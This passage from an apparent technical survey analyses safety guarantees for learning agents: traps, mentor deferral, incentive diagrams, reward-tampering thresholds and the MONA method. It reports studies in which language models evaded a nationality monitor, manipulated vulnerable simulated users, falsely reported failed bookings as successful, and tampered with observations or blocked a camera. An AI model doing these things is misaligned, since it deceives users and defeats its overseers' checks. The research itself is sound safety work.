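Discounted guarantees are less demanding. To show that falls reduce the robot's value by less than 1%, the designer must show that $e$ is below about $0.01(1-\gamma)$, which takes around $300/(1-\gamma)$ steps without a fall. This is 30,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and 3 million at 0.9999. The designer needs this much evidence for every state and action that the robot will use, and each fall in the data wrecks a robot.

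If a crew recovers a fallen robot with probability $r$ per step, the long-run average becomes $r/(r+e)$, where $e$ is the unmodelled fall rate, and the guarantee is continuous again. With $e = 0.0001$, the average drops only from 1 to 0.99 if $r = 0.01$, but it drops below 0.01 if $r$ is one in a million. Many theorems in reinforcement learning assume ergodicity, meaning that an agent can get from every state to every other. This assumption rules out traps, and therefore the jump in the average.

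### Why learning the best policy means trying everything

Traps do the most harm to agents that learn by trial and error. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments with two actions each. In one, the first action earns 1 point per step and the second leads to a trap that earns 0 forever. In the other, the actions swap roles. An agent cannot tell the environments apart before its first move, so any learning method enters the trap with probability at least one half in one of them.

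One response is to require only asymptotic optimality, which means that in the long run the agent does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent already in a trap meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this weak aim is dangerous. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer program could simulate, and its true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. For the event of its own destruction, this means the agent is either destroyed or ends up so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself, which they call incapacitation.

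The proof uses a lemma that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment never stops trying any sequence of actions. Suppose it stops trying some sequence after nine attempts, though it has endless opportunities for a tenth. Consider a second environment that matches the true one until the tenth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it sees the same history in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment it permanently misses the maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. The agent must therefore keep trying every sequence, including those that might kill it. If each attempt at a sequence has a 1% chance of killing the agent, it survives 500 attempts with probability 0.7%.

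The same argument applies if the designer asks only that the agent come within 0.05 of the best attainable value, on a scale from 0 to 1. As long as the agent's own value is below 0.95, the imagined paradise is still better by more than 0.05. Only an agent that already earns more than 0.95 can stop exploring.

The theorem sets no deadline, however. An agent could satisfy it by trying the fatal action after a billion years, and people might retire it long before then. The result also depends heavily on requiring the agent to cope with every computable environment. An agent that rules out sudden paradise has no reason to look for it. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, can also decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, though when it does depends on its prior. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this reasonable.

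The Mentee agent leaves exploration to a mentor. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. This guarantee compares the agent with the mentor rather than with the best possible policy, so it depends on who the mentor is and on how well the agent can generalise from the mentor's behaviour.

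### An advisor who never takes a fatal action

Kosoy's delegative agent asks an advisor when it is unsure that an action is safe. It keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under it for a fixed interval. It takes an action without asking only if every hypothesis still on the list gives the advisor a nonzero chance of taking that action. The agent removes hypotheses that become too improbable, which lets it take small, calculated risks.

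Kosoy proves that the share of value the agent loses is at most proportional to the fourth root of $1-\gamma$, and that the number of requests for help is at most proportional to the inverse of that root. Making the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, 16 times as long therefore halves the bound on the share lost and doubles the bound on requests. The constants are large. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, then with ten hypotheses, five actions and an advisor who takes the optimal action at least 10% of the time, the bound on the share lost falls to 10% only when $1-\gamma$ is around $10^{-12}$.

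The proof assumes that the advisor takes trap actions with probability exactly zero, and the agent treats an action as safe if every hypothesis gives the advisor a nonzero chance of taking it. A learned model of the advisor rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero. If every hypothesis gives a one-in-a-billion chance that the advisor drives over the edge of the dock, that action passes the test, and the robot will drive over the edge without asking if its current plan leads there. A designer could treat any probability below some threshold as zero, such as half the advisor's minimum chance of taking an optimal action. This would leave room for error, but the agent would ask more often, and Kosoy's bounds do not cover that version.

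The definition of a trap has a similar edge case. An action counts as safe if it does not lower the best value attainable in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Suppose that even careful driving beside the dock carries a one-in-a-million chance of falling per step. In that limit, careful driving and driving straight over the edge are both worth 0, so both count as safe. The regret bound still holds, but it becomes small only at discount factors so close to 1 that even careful driving is worth almost nothing.

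The list of hypotheses must also contain the true environment. If it does not, something may happen to which every hypothesis assigned probability zero. Updating the agent's beliefs then means dividing by zero, and Kosoy's algorithm does not specify what the agent does in that case.

In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, one participant proposed a looser assumption, that the advisor never strays further from the best path than the agent could make up in a limited time. Another objected that this assumption usually can't hold in the real world. The first replied that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately and give an approximate guarantee. That argument seems right for a warehouse with a rail along the dock, but less so for a task where ordinary-looking actions can be fatal.

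### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

A finite list of hypotheses is a strong assumption, and an agent in the real world may never see the same state twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list with a notion of similarity. In each of $T$ rounds the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all $T$ rounds. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's survival probability minus its own.

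Some safety guarantees for agents that learn from a mentor assume that knowledge carries over between similar inputs. Under this assumption, if the agent copies the mentor's action from an input at distance $\Delta$ from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most $L\Delta$, for some constant $L$.

Even with this assumption, the problem cannot be solved in general. Any agent whose rate of asking goes to zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, so in the worst case it is almost sure to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would have avoided. For example, suppose an agent receives one million inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, $L = 1$, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions. The range is divided into 32,000 sections, and the correct action in each is chosen at random from two. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most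 dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 64,000. The questions reveal the correct action in at most 1,000 sections, and the agent can only guess in the rest. Each wrong guess is nearly harmless, but the agent makes about half a million of them, so it avoids a catastrophe with a probability of only about 2%, while the mentor always avoids one.

The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes weren't fatal. The agent runs a standard learning method on that class and asks the mentor whenever the nearest relevant example is too far away. The learning method keeps mistakes few, and the distance check keeps each one small. As $T$ grows, both the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe and how often it asks go to zero.

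Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to an agent that must also earn reward in an MDP with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward over $T$ steps with what the mentor would earn alone from the same starting state. By this measure, an agent that falls into a trap on its first step loses nearly everything, whereas asymptotic optimality would not penalize it. The key step is to show that if the agent's action shifts the next-state probabilities by $x$ compared with the mentor's, the agent loses at most about $xT$ in later reward. If the total shift over the run goes to zero, the loss divided by $T$ also goes to zero.

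The improvement can be extremely slow. If each state consists of $n$ numbers, the rate at which the agent asks for help falls like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants, the rate reaches 1% after $10^8$ steps for $n = 1$ and after $10^{44}$ steps for $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent examples at the start would help.

Three of the assumptions can fail to varying degrees. With $n = 1$, $L = 1$, a simple policy class, 100 million steps and constants again left out, the agent makes about 1,400 mistakes. Each is at most 0.0001 from a known example, so the agent's extra risk of catastrophe is at most about 14%.

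- If the agent misjudges distances by up to 0.001, each mistake can be eleven times as dangerous. The bound rises above 1 and guarantees nothing.
- If the closest policy in the class disagrees with the mentor in 1 case out of 10,000, the agent can make 10,000 further mistakes, which adds another 1 to the bound.
- If the mentor has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the mentor's own risk over the run is about 10%, and the agent's guarantee starts from there.

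For any fixed number of steps, the bound shrinks back as these errors shrink. But longer runs require smaller errors, for the same reason that $e$ has to be small relative to $1-\gamma$.

The similarity assumption can also fail abruptly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where the risk of cancer might jump at a diameter of 3 millimetres. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would then be close in size but call for different treatment. The paper argues that a better description of the images would place the two cases far apart, but finding that description requires already knowing where the risk jumps.

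In 2024, Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that an agent can be almost certain to make a fatal mistake if it can't rely on similarity between inputs. Suppose the mentor brakes only when the input falls in one hidden section out of 32,000, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. An agent that can ask the mentor 1,000 questions has about a 3% chance of finding the section. Over a million rounds, the section comes up about 30 times, so the agent almost certainly makes a fatal mistake, even though the mentor's policy is a single interval that an agent could easily learn if mistakes weren't fatal.

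The agent also has to know when an input is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. A practical detector is likely to have a small average error and an occasional large one, and if it mistakes even one unfamiliar input for a familiar one, the harm from that step is no longer limited.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

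Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use pessimism to decide when an agent should defer to a trusted mentor. The agent starts from AIXI's prior, extended to allow rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. In the true environment, every reward lies between 0 and 1. After a long run of such rewards, the agent expects them to continue, so it sees little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value of the agent's best plan falls to $-1$ or lower. Mentors also take over at random times, with decreasing frequency, so that the agent can learn from their strategies.

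The safety proof reverses the argument that a curious agent must try everything. Take a simple event that has never happened, such as a wheel crossing the edge of the dock. The prior includes environments that match the true one until this event and then give a reward of $-L$ forever, and past data cannot rule them out. Their combined weight is at least about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. Once the agent gives them a probability of at least $2/(L+1)$, it predicts a value of at most $-1$ for causing the event, and the mentor takes control. So if $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$, for a fixed constant $C$, the optimising part of the agent never causes the event before a mentor does.

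Mentors therefore need to know a safe action but don't have to recognise every dangerous one. However, when a mentor accidentally causes the event, the agent learns that it is survivable, so even rare mistakes gradually weaken the protection. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required size, the guarantee covers the first 36 occurrences of the event, and after that the agent may cause it too.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps, among the first $T$, on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ for any positive $\varepsilon$, so the share of such steps goes to zero. Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee compares performance from the agent's current situation onward. An agent that has already fallen into a trap can therefore still meet it, and only the safety property protects against traps.

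The choice of $L$ involves a trade-off between the two guarantees. An event that takes 20 bits to describe requires $L$ to be at least about a million, even if $C$ is zero. At that value of $L$, if the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, the bound on the root-mean-square shortfall from a single mentor drops below 0.1 only after about $3\times10^{49}$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound also allows the safety trigger to fire on about 7 billion steps. These are upper limits, and the agent might do much better. But the random handovers are part of the design, and at the same discount factor the mentor would be in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 4% around step one trillion.

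Like Kosoy's agent, this one needs the true environment to be among its hypotheses. The prior includes every computable environment, which makes that assumption mild, but nobody can compute with such a prior. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it. The approximation would have to be extremely precise about events that have never happened. With $L$ at a million, a probability of two in a million of permanent disaster is enough to make the agent call the mentor, so a network that underestimates that probability by two in a million cancels the pessimism. Raising $L$ protects against more events in theory, but in practice it requires the network to be even more precise. Training can't correct this error, because the data contain no examples of the event.

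Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested the agent, and they list further limits. The agent treats good and bad surprises alike, so it will avoid some useful actions that no mentor has shown it. At any practical $L$, the guarantee does not cover catastrophes that take a long description. A mentor who takes over inherits whatever situation the agent has created. If the agent has already built a successor without the handcuffs, the mentor may be unable to stop that successor.

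## When a small modelling error creates an incentive to manipulate or tamper

Agents fall into traps when they misjudge their surroundings, but an agent that judges them correctly may still do harm if it can earn more reward by changing what the reward depends on, such as a sensor, a user's opinions or the person who scores its work. If its model contains no way to influence these things, it has no incentive to try. But the model may wrongly include such an influence, or omit a real one until the agent learns more. Whether a tiny influence changes the agent's behaviour depends on how much the agent can gain, how long the gain lasts and whether its objective counts the gain.

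### A path from action to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define such incentives in *Agent Incentives* using causal influence diagrams. These graphs have separate kinds of node for the agent's decision, its utility (the quantity it maximises) and everything else. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. For example, if a system recommends posts and earns a point per click, arrows run from its choice of posts to both the clicks and the user's opinions, and from the opinions to the clicks.

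An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if influencing $X$ alone would change its expected utility. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take if the agent made decision $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility when $X$ takes that value but the agent otherwise follows its policy. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and some decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

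Suppose users click on a calm post 50% of the time and on a polarising post 40% of the time. Seeing the polarising post also shifts the user's opinion, which makes a click on any post $s$ percentage points more likely. If the recommender could show the calm post to a user with the shifted opinion, it would get clicks $50+s$ percent of the time instead of 50. The recommender therefore has an incentive to influence the user's opinion for any nonzero $s$, even 0.001. But it shows the polarising post only if $s$ exceeds 10, because only then is $40+s$ greater than 50.

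Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. If no such chain exists, no choice of probabilities and payoffs can create the incentive. If one exists, at least one choice does, but the actual probabilities and payoffs may not. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a similar test, with the same limitation, for an agent that could set the variable directly.

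A tiny effect can therefore change the test's answer. A recommender that moves opinions by one part in a billion gets the same answer as one that radicalises its users. The test is useful when designers can be sure that an arrow is missing, for example because two machines share no connection. When the diagram comes from data, a negligibly weak arrow is hard to tell from a missing one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strengths of different incentives.

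### The tampering threshold

To find out when an agent acts on an incentive, we need the sizes of the gain and the cost. Suppose the warehouse robot gets its reward from a camera. If it gives up 0.1 points to knock the camera, then with probability $p$ the camera credits it with an extra 0.5 points at every step from then on. Let $c$ be the cost and $g$ the gain per step. A gain of $g$ at every step forever is worth $g/(1-\gamma)$, so knocking the camera raises the robot's expected score when

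$$p\,\frac{g}{1-\gamma} > c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c\,(1-\gamma)}{g}.$$

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the value of success from 50 points to 500 and lowers the threshold from 0.002 to 0.0002.

| Discount factor | Value of success | Chance of success above which tampering pays | Cost that would deter a robot with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 2 in 100 | 0.05 |
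| 0.99 | 50 | 2 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 2 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 0.999999 | 500,000 | 2 in 10 million | 5,000 |

At any fixed discount factor, a robot that believes the chance of success is zero can be wrong by up to the threshold and still leave the camera alone. This margin shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$, as does the tolerable risk of falling off the dock. If the robot instead maximises its long-run average reward, a one-time loss does not change that average, so any positive chance of success gives it an incentive to tamper.

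Tampering can be likely to succeed eventually even when each attempt has a low chance of success. If the robot can try again after each failure with the same chance, it faces the same choice each time, so the threshold doesn't change. Suppose the true chance is 0.003 and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot that estimates the chance correctly knocks the camera at every step until it succeeds, which happens within 1,000 steps in 95% of runs, while a robot that estimates it at 0.001 never tries.

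### A model that contains no influence

One design relies on the agent's model having no link between its actions and the camera. This works if the estimated chance that a knock affects the camera is below the threshold, but learned models often assign small probabilities to events that never happened. Suppose the records show trolleys bumping the camera 300 times without affecting it. Raw frequencies put the chance at zero, but adding one imaginary observation of each outcome, as in the dock example, puts it at 1 in 302, or 0.0033, and a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 starts knocking the camera. It would take about 500 harmless bumps to bring the estimate below the threshold, or about 5,000 at a discount factor of 0.999.

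The opposite error makes the robot look safe only until it learns better, as with the robot that underestimated the chance of an interruption.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this problem in systems that learn by trial and error. The paper calls an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warns that changing the learning algorithm can reveal it. For example, a recommender that predicts clicks can do better by improving its predictions, or by changing who uses the site and what they like until its users are easier to predict.

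*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the simulation from that work. Several recommenders learn side by side, each by small updates on its own users' clicks. At intervals, the best-scoring recommenders replace the worst. An update that scores only the current prediction doesn't reward a recommender for making its future users more predictable, but the replacement step does, because recommenders with more predictable users score higher. Over time, the recommenders attract predictable users and make their tastes more predictable still.

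Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it would not benefit from the users it had influenced. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that this weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because each recommender returns to the same users after a full rotation. In the camera example, a robot that rotated among 20 cameras would collect the extra reward on only 1 step in 20. This would raise the threshold about twentyfold, but a longer horizon would lower it again.

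### An objective that ignores the influence

Another design lets the agent know about the influence but gives it no reward for using it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose this for what they call delicate state, meaning parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example. Let $Z$ be the delicate state and $\bar a$ some default action. Their path-specific objective scores an action $a$ by the utility it would produce if $Z$ developed as it would under $\bar a$:

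$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right].$$

The rest of the world responds to $a$ as usual. In the diagram, this removes the arrows from the agent's actions to $Z$, so no chain runs from those actions through $Z$ to the utility.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent computes its score as if the person stays where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. The researchers also made the agent act at random 10% of the time. It then sometimes pushed the person in by accident and took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

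Now suppose the designers forecast the person's position with a learned model, and the training records include some pushes. After a push, the forecast gives a small probability $\lambda$ that the path is clear. If the path is blocked, the agent can still take the long one, so it expects $10\lambda + (1-\lambda) = 1 + 9\lambda$ points from pushing. This is more than the 1 point it gets without pushing for every positive $\lambda$, so the guarantee holds only when $\lambda = 0$. With a 0.1-point penalty for pushing, the agent would have no incentive to push as long as $\lambda$ stayed below about 1.1%.

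Designers can prevent this leak by giving the forecast no information about the agent's action. The forecast may then be badly wrong without making a push worthwhile. For example, it might predict that the path clears 5% of the time, whatever the agent does. This is an advantage over a model that contains no influence, because the incentive to push is zero due to how the designers compute the score, and more data can't change that.

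The same leak can occur in a remedy that Everitt and colleagues suggest for recommenders, which is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of what the user originally liked. If that model learns from users who had already read a series of polarising posts, its predictions include the effect of those posts. To avoid this, they suggest training it on posts that users see individually.

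The designers must also specify the delicate state correctly. If they protect users' opinions but not their moods, the recommender can still gain by making users anxious if anxious users click more. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also note that, in the delicate settings they study, experiments can't identify a path-specific effect beyond a single step, because nobody can observe an action affecting one part of the world while another part stays as it would have been without the action. A simulator can compute the effect, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

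The method was tested on the recommender simulation, with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments, over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds. Three ways of forecasting users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences by similar amounts, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Moving recommenders between groups reduced drift at first, but eventually improved their accuracy and led to more drift.

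None of the methods stopped the drift, because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the agent's incentive to influence the delicate state is enough only if that state is stable, meaning that any influence the agent has on it as a side effect is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider stability hard to prove.

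### One step at a time

The tampering threshold falls as the horizon grows, so a designer might also shorten the horizon. An agent that maximises only its current step's reward ignores later gains, however likely they are. To keep such an agent useful, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which adds an overseer's approval to each step's reward. The approval is based on the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, and the agent receives it at once.

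A proof using causal influence diagrams shows that an agent trained with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) has a control incentive on the state its action produces and on that step's reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards. MONA still doesn't prevent the agent from misleading the overseer about its current action, or from using any other trick that increases its reward within a single step.

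When the robot knocks the camera, it loses 0.1 points. If the overseer correctly sees no use in this but its approval of any action may be off by up to $a$ points, the robot knocks the camera only if $2a$ exceeds 0.1. The discount factor doesn't appear in this condition, but the overseer's errors probably grow with the length of the task, since predicting the rest of a long task is harder. If a plan is worth 500 points and the overseer's estimates are off by 1%, the errors are 5 points, fifty times what the robot loses by knocking the camera. These errors lead to tampering only if they happen to make knocking the camera look better than the alternatives.

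Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code, and its reward for the code depended on passing its own tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary reinforcement learning over both steps, the model learned to write correct but easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA version earned less measured reward and wrote better code.

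In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The MONA model scored roughly 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher while rarely triggering the monitor, because it described English applicants, whom the data said to reject, in more doubtful terms than Welsh ones. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced the performance of the model with ordinary training but not that of the MONA model.

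They then restored the missing arrow by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and using the result as approval, instead of asking an overseer whether the summary looked useful. The model was still optimising one step at a time, but it again learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. Approval therefore has to come from what the overseer expects, not from actual outcomes. Even a more expert overseer could let outcomes back in. If a prediction market set the approval, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward.

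MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. An agent may take the first step of a trick because that step looks good for other reasons, and then complete the trick. A longer horizon can also lower the score. In one small example by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

MONA also loses some performance, because the agent won't learn a brilliant plan that the overseer fails to recognise. If the approval equals the true expected reward from letting a human expert finish the task, the agent still does at least as well as that expert. Because of this loss, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, where they judged that better monitoring would be enough.

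### Finding the users who reward manipulation

The tampering threshold can also apply to a system that deals with many people. Suppose a harmful reply gains a point of feedback from a manipulable user and loses a point from anyone else. Sending it raises expected feedback only if the user is more likely than not to be manipulable. If 2% of users are manipulable and the system can't tell them apart from the rest, it has no incentive to send the reply. But if a user writes a phrase that is 49 times as common among manipulable users, the probability that they are manipulable rises to one half, and any stronger clue creates an incentive to send the harmful reply.

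In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this kind of targeting in simulated conversations. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on ratings from other language models that played the users. After each round, they used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. This rule uses only the ranking, so once a harmful reply ranks near the top, it doesn't matter how small its lead is.

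In therapy-like conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging habits such as gambling or drug use. Their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' habits and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It learned the same behaviour faster when the only difference between the two groups was a preference for red or blue.

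The model targeted users less precisely when it had weaker clues about who was manipulable. In one test, the two kinds of user were equally common and opened the conversation in the same way, so the model could tell them apart only from later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to change with the share of manipulable users, as the threshold implies.

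Ordinary safety tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem, as the model trained with 2% manipulable users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in one task it led to subtler manipulation. A booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and after the filtering it nudged users away from booking at all.

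The simulations were unrealistic in some ways. For example, the booking tool always failed, and no real people took part. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to 10 steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. Their results therefore don't show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse.

### Gradual or abrupt onset

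The best plan switches suddenly when the chance of success crosses the threshold, but training usually moves a policy in small steps. In the experiment on user feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In the loan task, the model first found a way to hide nationality that needed little coordination between its two steps, and later a better one that needed more. Regular inspection of the model during training might have caught the early signs, though the loan monitor did not.

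Observers may not see tampering begin in a model that is already capable. In one gridworld that Çağatan and Zhao adapted, the agent's task is to water tomatoes, but it can also alter its observations so that every tomato looks watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, scored 13.26 on the observed reward but 3.41 on a hidden measure of the tomatoes actually watered. Çağatan and Zhao consider this gap consistent with exploiting the altered observations. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures. The models had no description of the goal, so confusion may explain part of GPT-5-mini's gap.

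In another gridworld, GPT-5-mini was meant to sail a boat around a circuit. From step 36 of one episode, it went back and forth over a single tile to collect the reward there, and it noted this in its reasoning. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on four gridworlds, not including the tomato one, the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. They explain that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and then stopped exploring before they found a safer one.

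In a third test, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues varied the horizon directly. They used a small grid where an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in two. The second box raises the agent's total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so blocking the camera gives a higher score whenever there is time to push in both boxes.

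With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did what the designers wanted, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with the shortest horizons no longer solved the task reliably, so the agent needed to look further ahead. Even with large errors, at some horizon the agent performed well without blocking the camera. The researchers could find that horizon because they had written down the intended score, which subtracts a point for the second box. A designer who sees only the measured reward would see it rise when the agent starts blocking the camera.

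## How a Bayesian agent's actions respond to small changes in its prior

The robot with the camera changed its behaviour when its estimate of one small probability crossed a threshold. When the data contain little information about such a probability, a Bayesian agent's estimate depends mostly on its prior, which designers often choose for convenience. Before the agent sees any data, a small change in the prior only slightly changes the value it can achieve, but after an unlikely observation, the same change can reverse its decision. Some priors also prevent the agent from making the observations that would correct them.

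### Before any data

Suppose a prior $w$ gives weight $w(\nu)$ to each environment $\nu$ on the agent's list. The value of a policy under the prior is a weighted average:

$$V_w^\pi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi.$$

Let $w'$ be a second prior whose total variation distance from $w$ is $e$, and let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. Going from $w$ to $w'$ moves a share $e$ of the weight, which changes every policy's average value by at most $Re$. The best achievable average value therefore also changes by at most $Re$. An agent that plans with $w'$ when $w$ is right loses at most $2Re$.

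In the warehouse with the raw reward, suppose the robot gives weight $w$ to an environment where the interruption happens half the time and the remaining weight to one where it never happens. The direct route is worth $42 - 71w$ and the button route 38. At $w = 0.05$ the direct route is worth 38.45, and the robot leaves the button alone. At $w = 0.06$ it is worth 37.74, and the robot presses the button in every run. The best value has fallen by 0.45 points, well within the bound of $142 \times 0.01 = 1.42$, but the chosen action has switched, as it can wherever two actions tie in value.

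*Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) proves a similar bound for agents that see the state only through a sensor. The prior there is over the starting state, but the state can include a fixed component that identifies the agent's environment. If the cost per step lies between 0 and $c_{\max}$, the lowest discounted cost changes by at most $2c_{\max}e/(1-\gamma)$, and planning with the wrong prior adds at most twice that to the lowest cost. The averaging argument above halves both bounds.

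Under weak convergence, the guarantee can fail. In one example, an agent has to guess a position that is either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability, and its loss is the squared error. Its sensor reports only whether the position is below 0.5, so it cannot distinguish the two positions. The best guess is therefore 0.75, with an expected loss of 1/16. If the agent's prior instead puts the lower position at 0.499, the agent believes the sensor reveals the position exactly and expects zero loss. In reality the sensor always reports "not below", so the agent always guesses 1, and its average loss is 1/8, twice the minimum. The loss stays at 1/8 however close the assumed position is to 0.5, as long as it is below 0.5.

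This failure occurs because the sensor's report jumps at 0.5. Kara and Yüksel prove that the costs and the planned policies converge if the distribution of readings changes continuously, in total variation, with the state. For a single decision, they also assume a bounded, continuous cost and a closed and bounded set of actions. Ordinary sensor noise with a smooth density meets the condition on readings. The result matters for priors that engineers fit to records, since these generally converge only weakly.

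### After an observation

Let $b$ be the probability that the agent's prior gives to the data $D$, and let $a$ be the probability that $D$ occurs and some hypothesis $H$ is true. The posterior probability of $H$ is $a/b$. A change of $e$ in the prior moves $a$ and $b$ by at most $e$ each, so

$$\left|\frac{a}{b}-\frac{a'}{b'}\right| \;\le\; \frac{|a-a'| + \frac{a'}{b'}\,|b-b'|}{b} \;\le\; \frac{2e}{b}.$$

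Tracking the probability of $H$ separately from that of its alternatives halves this bound to $e/b$. Either way, an unlikely observation magnifies the change. If $e$ and $b$ are both 0.001, the bound allows any posterior.

Suppose the warehouse robot's direct route now runs beside the loading dock, where a warning lamp lights in about one run in 1,000. Either a harmless electrical fault or a missing safety rail can light it. If the rail is missing, the robot falls at once and scores −100. The detour scores 38. Nobody interrupts the robot in this version. The two priors in the table differ by 0.001 in total variation.

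| | Prior A | Prior B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "all is normal, lamp stays off" | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Weight on "harmless fault, lamp lights" | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weight on "missing rail, lamp lights" | 0 | 0.001 |
| Value of the direct route before checking the lamp | 42 | 41.86 |
| Value of the direct route once the lamp is lit | 42 | −29 |
| Value of the detour | 38 | 38 |

Before checking the lamp, both robots prefer the direct route, and their estimates of its value differ by 0.14 points. Once the lamp lights, one robot drives past the dock and the other takes the detour. A much smaller change in the prior would also have reversed the decision, because the detour is better once the weight on a missing rail exceeds about 29 in a million.

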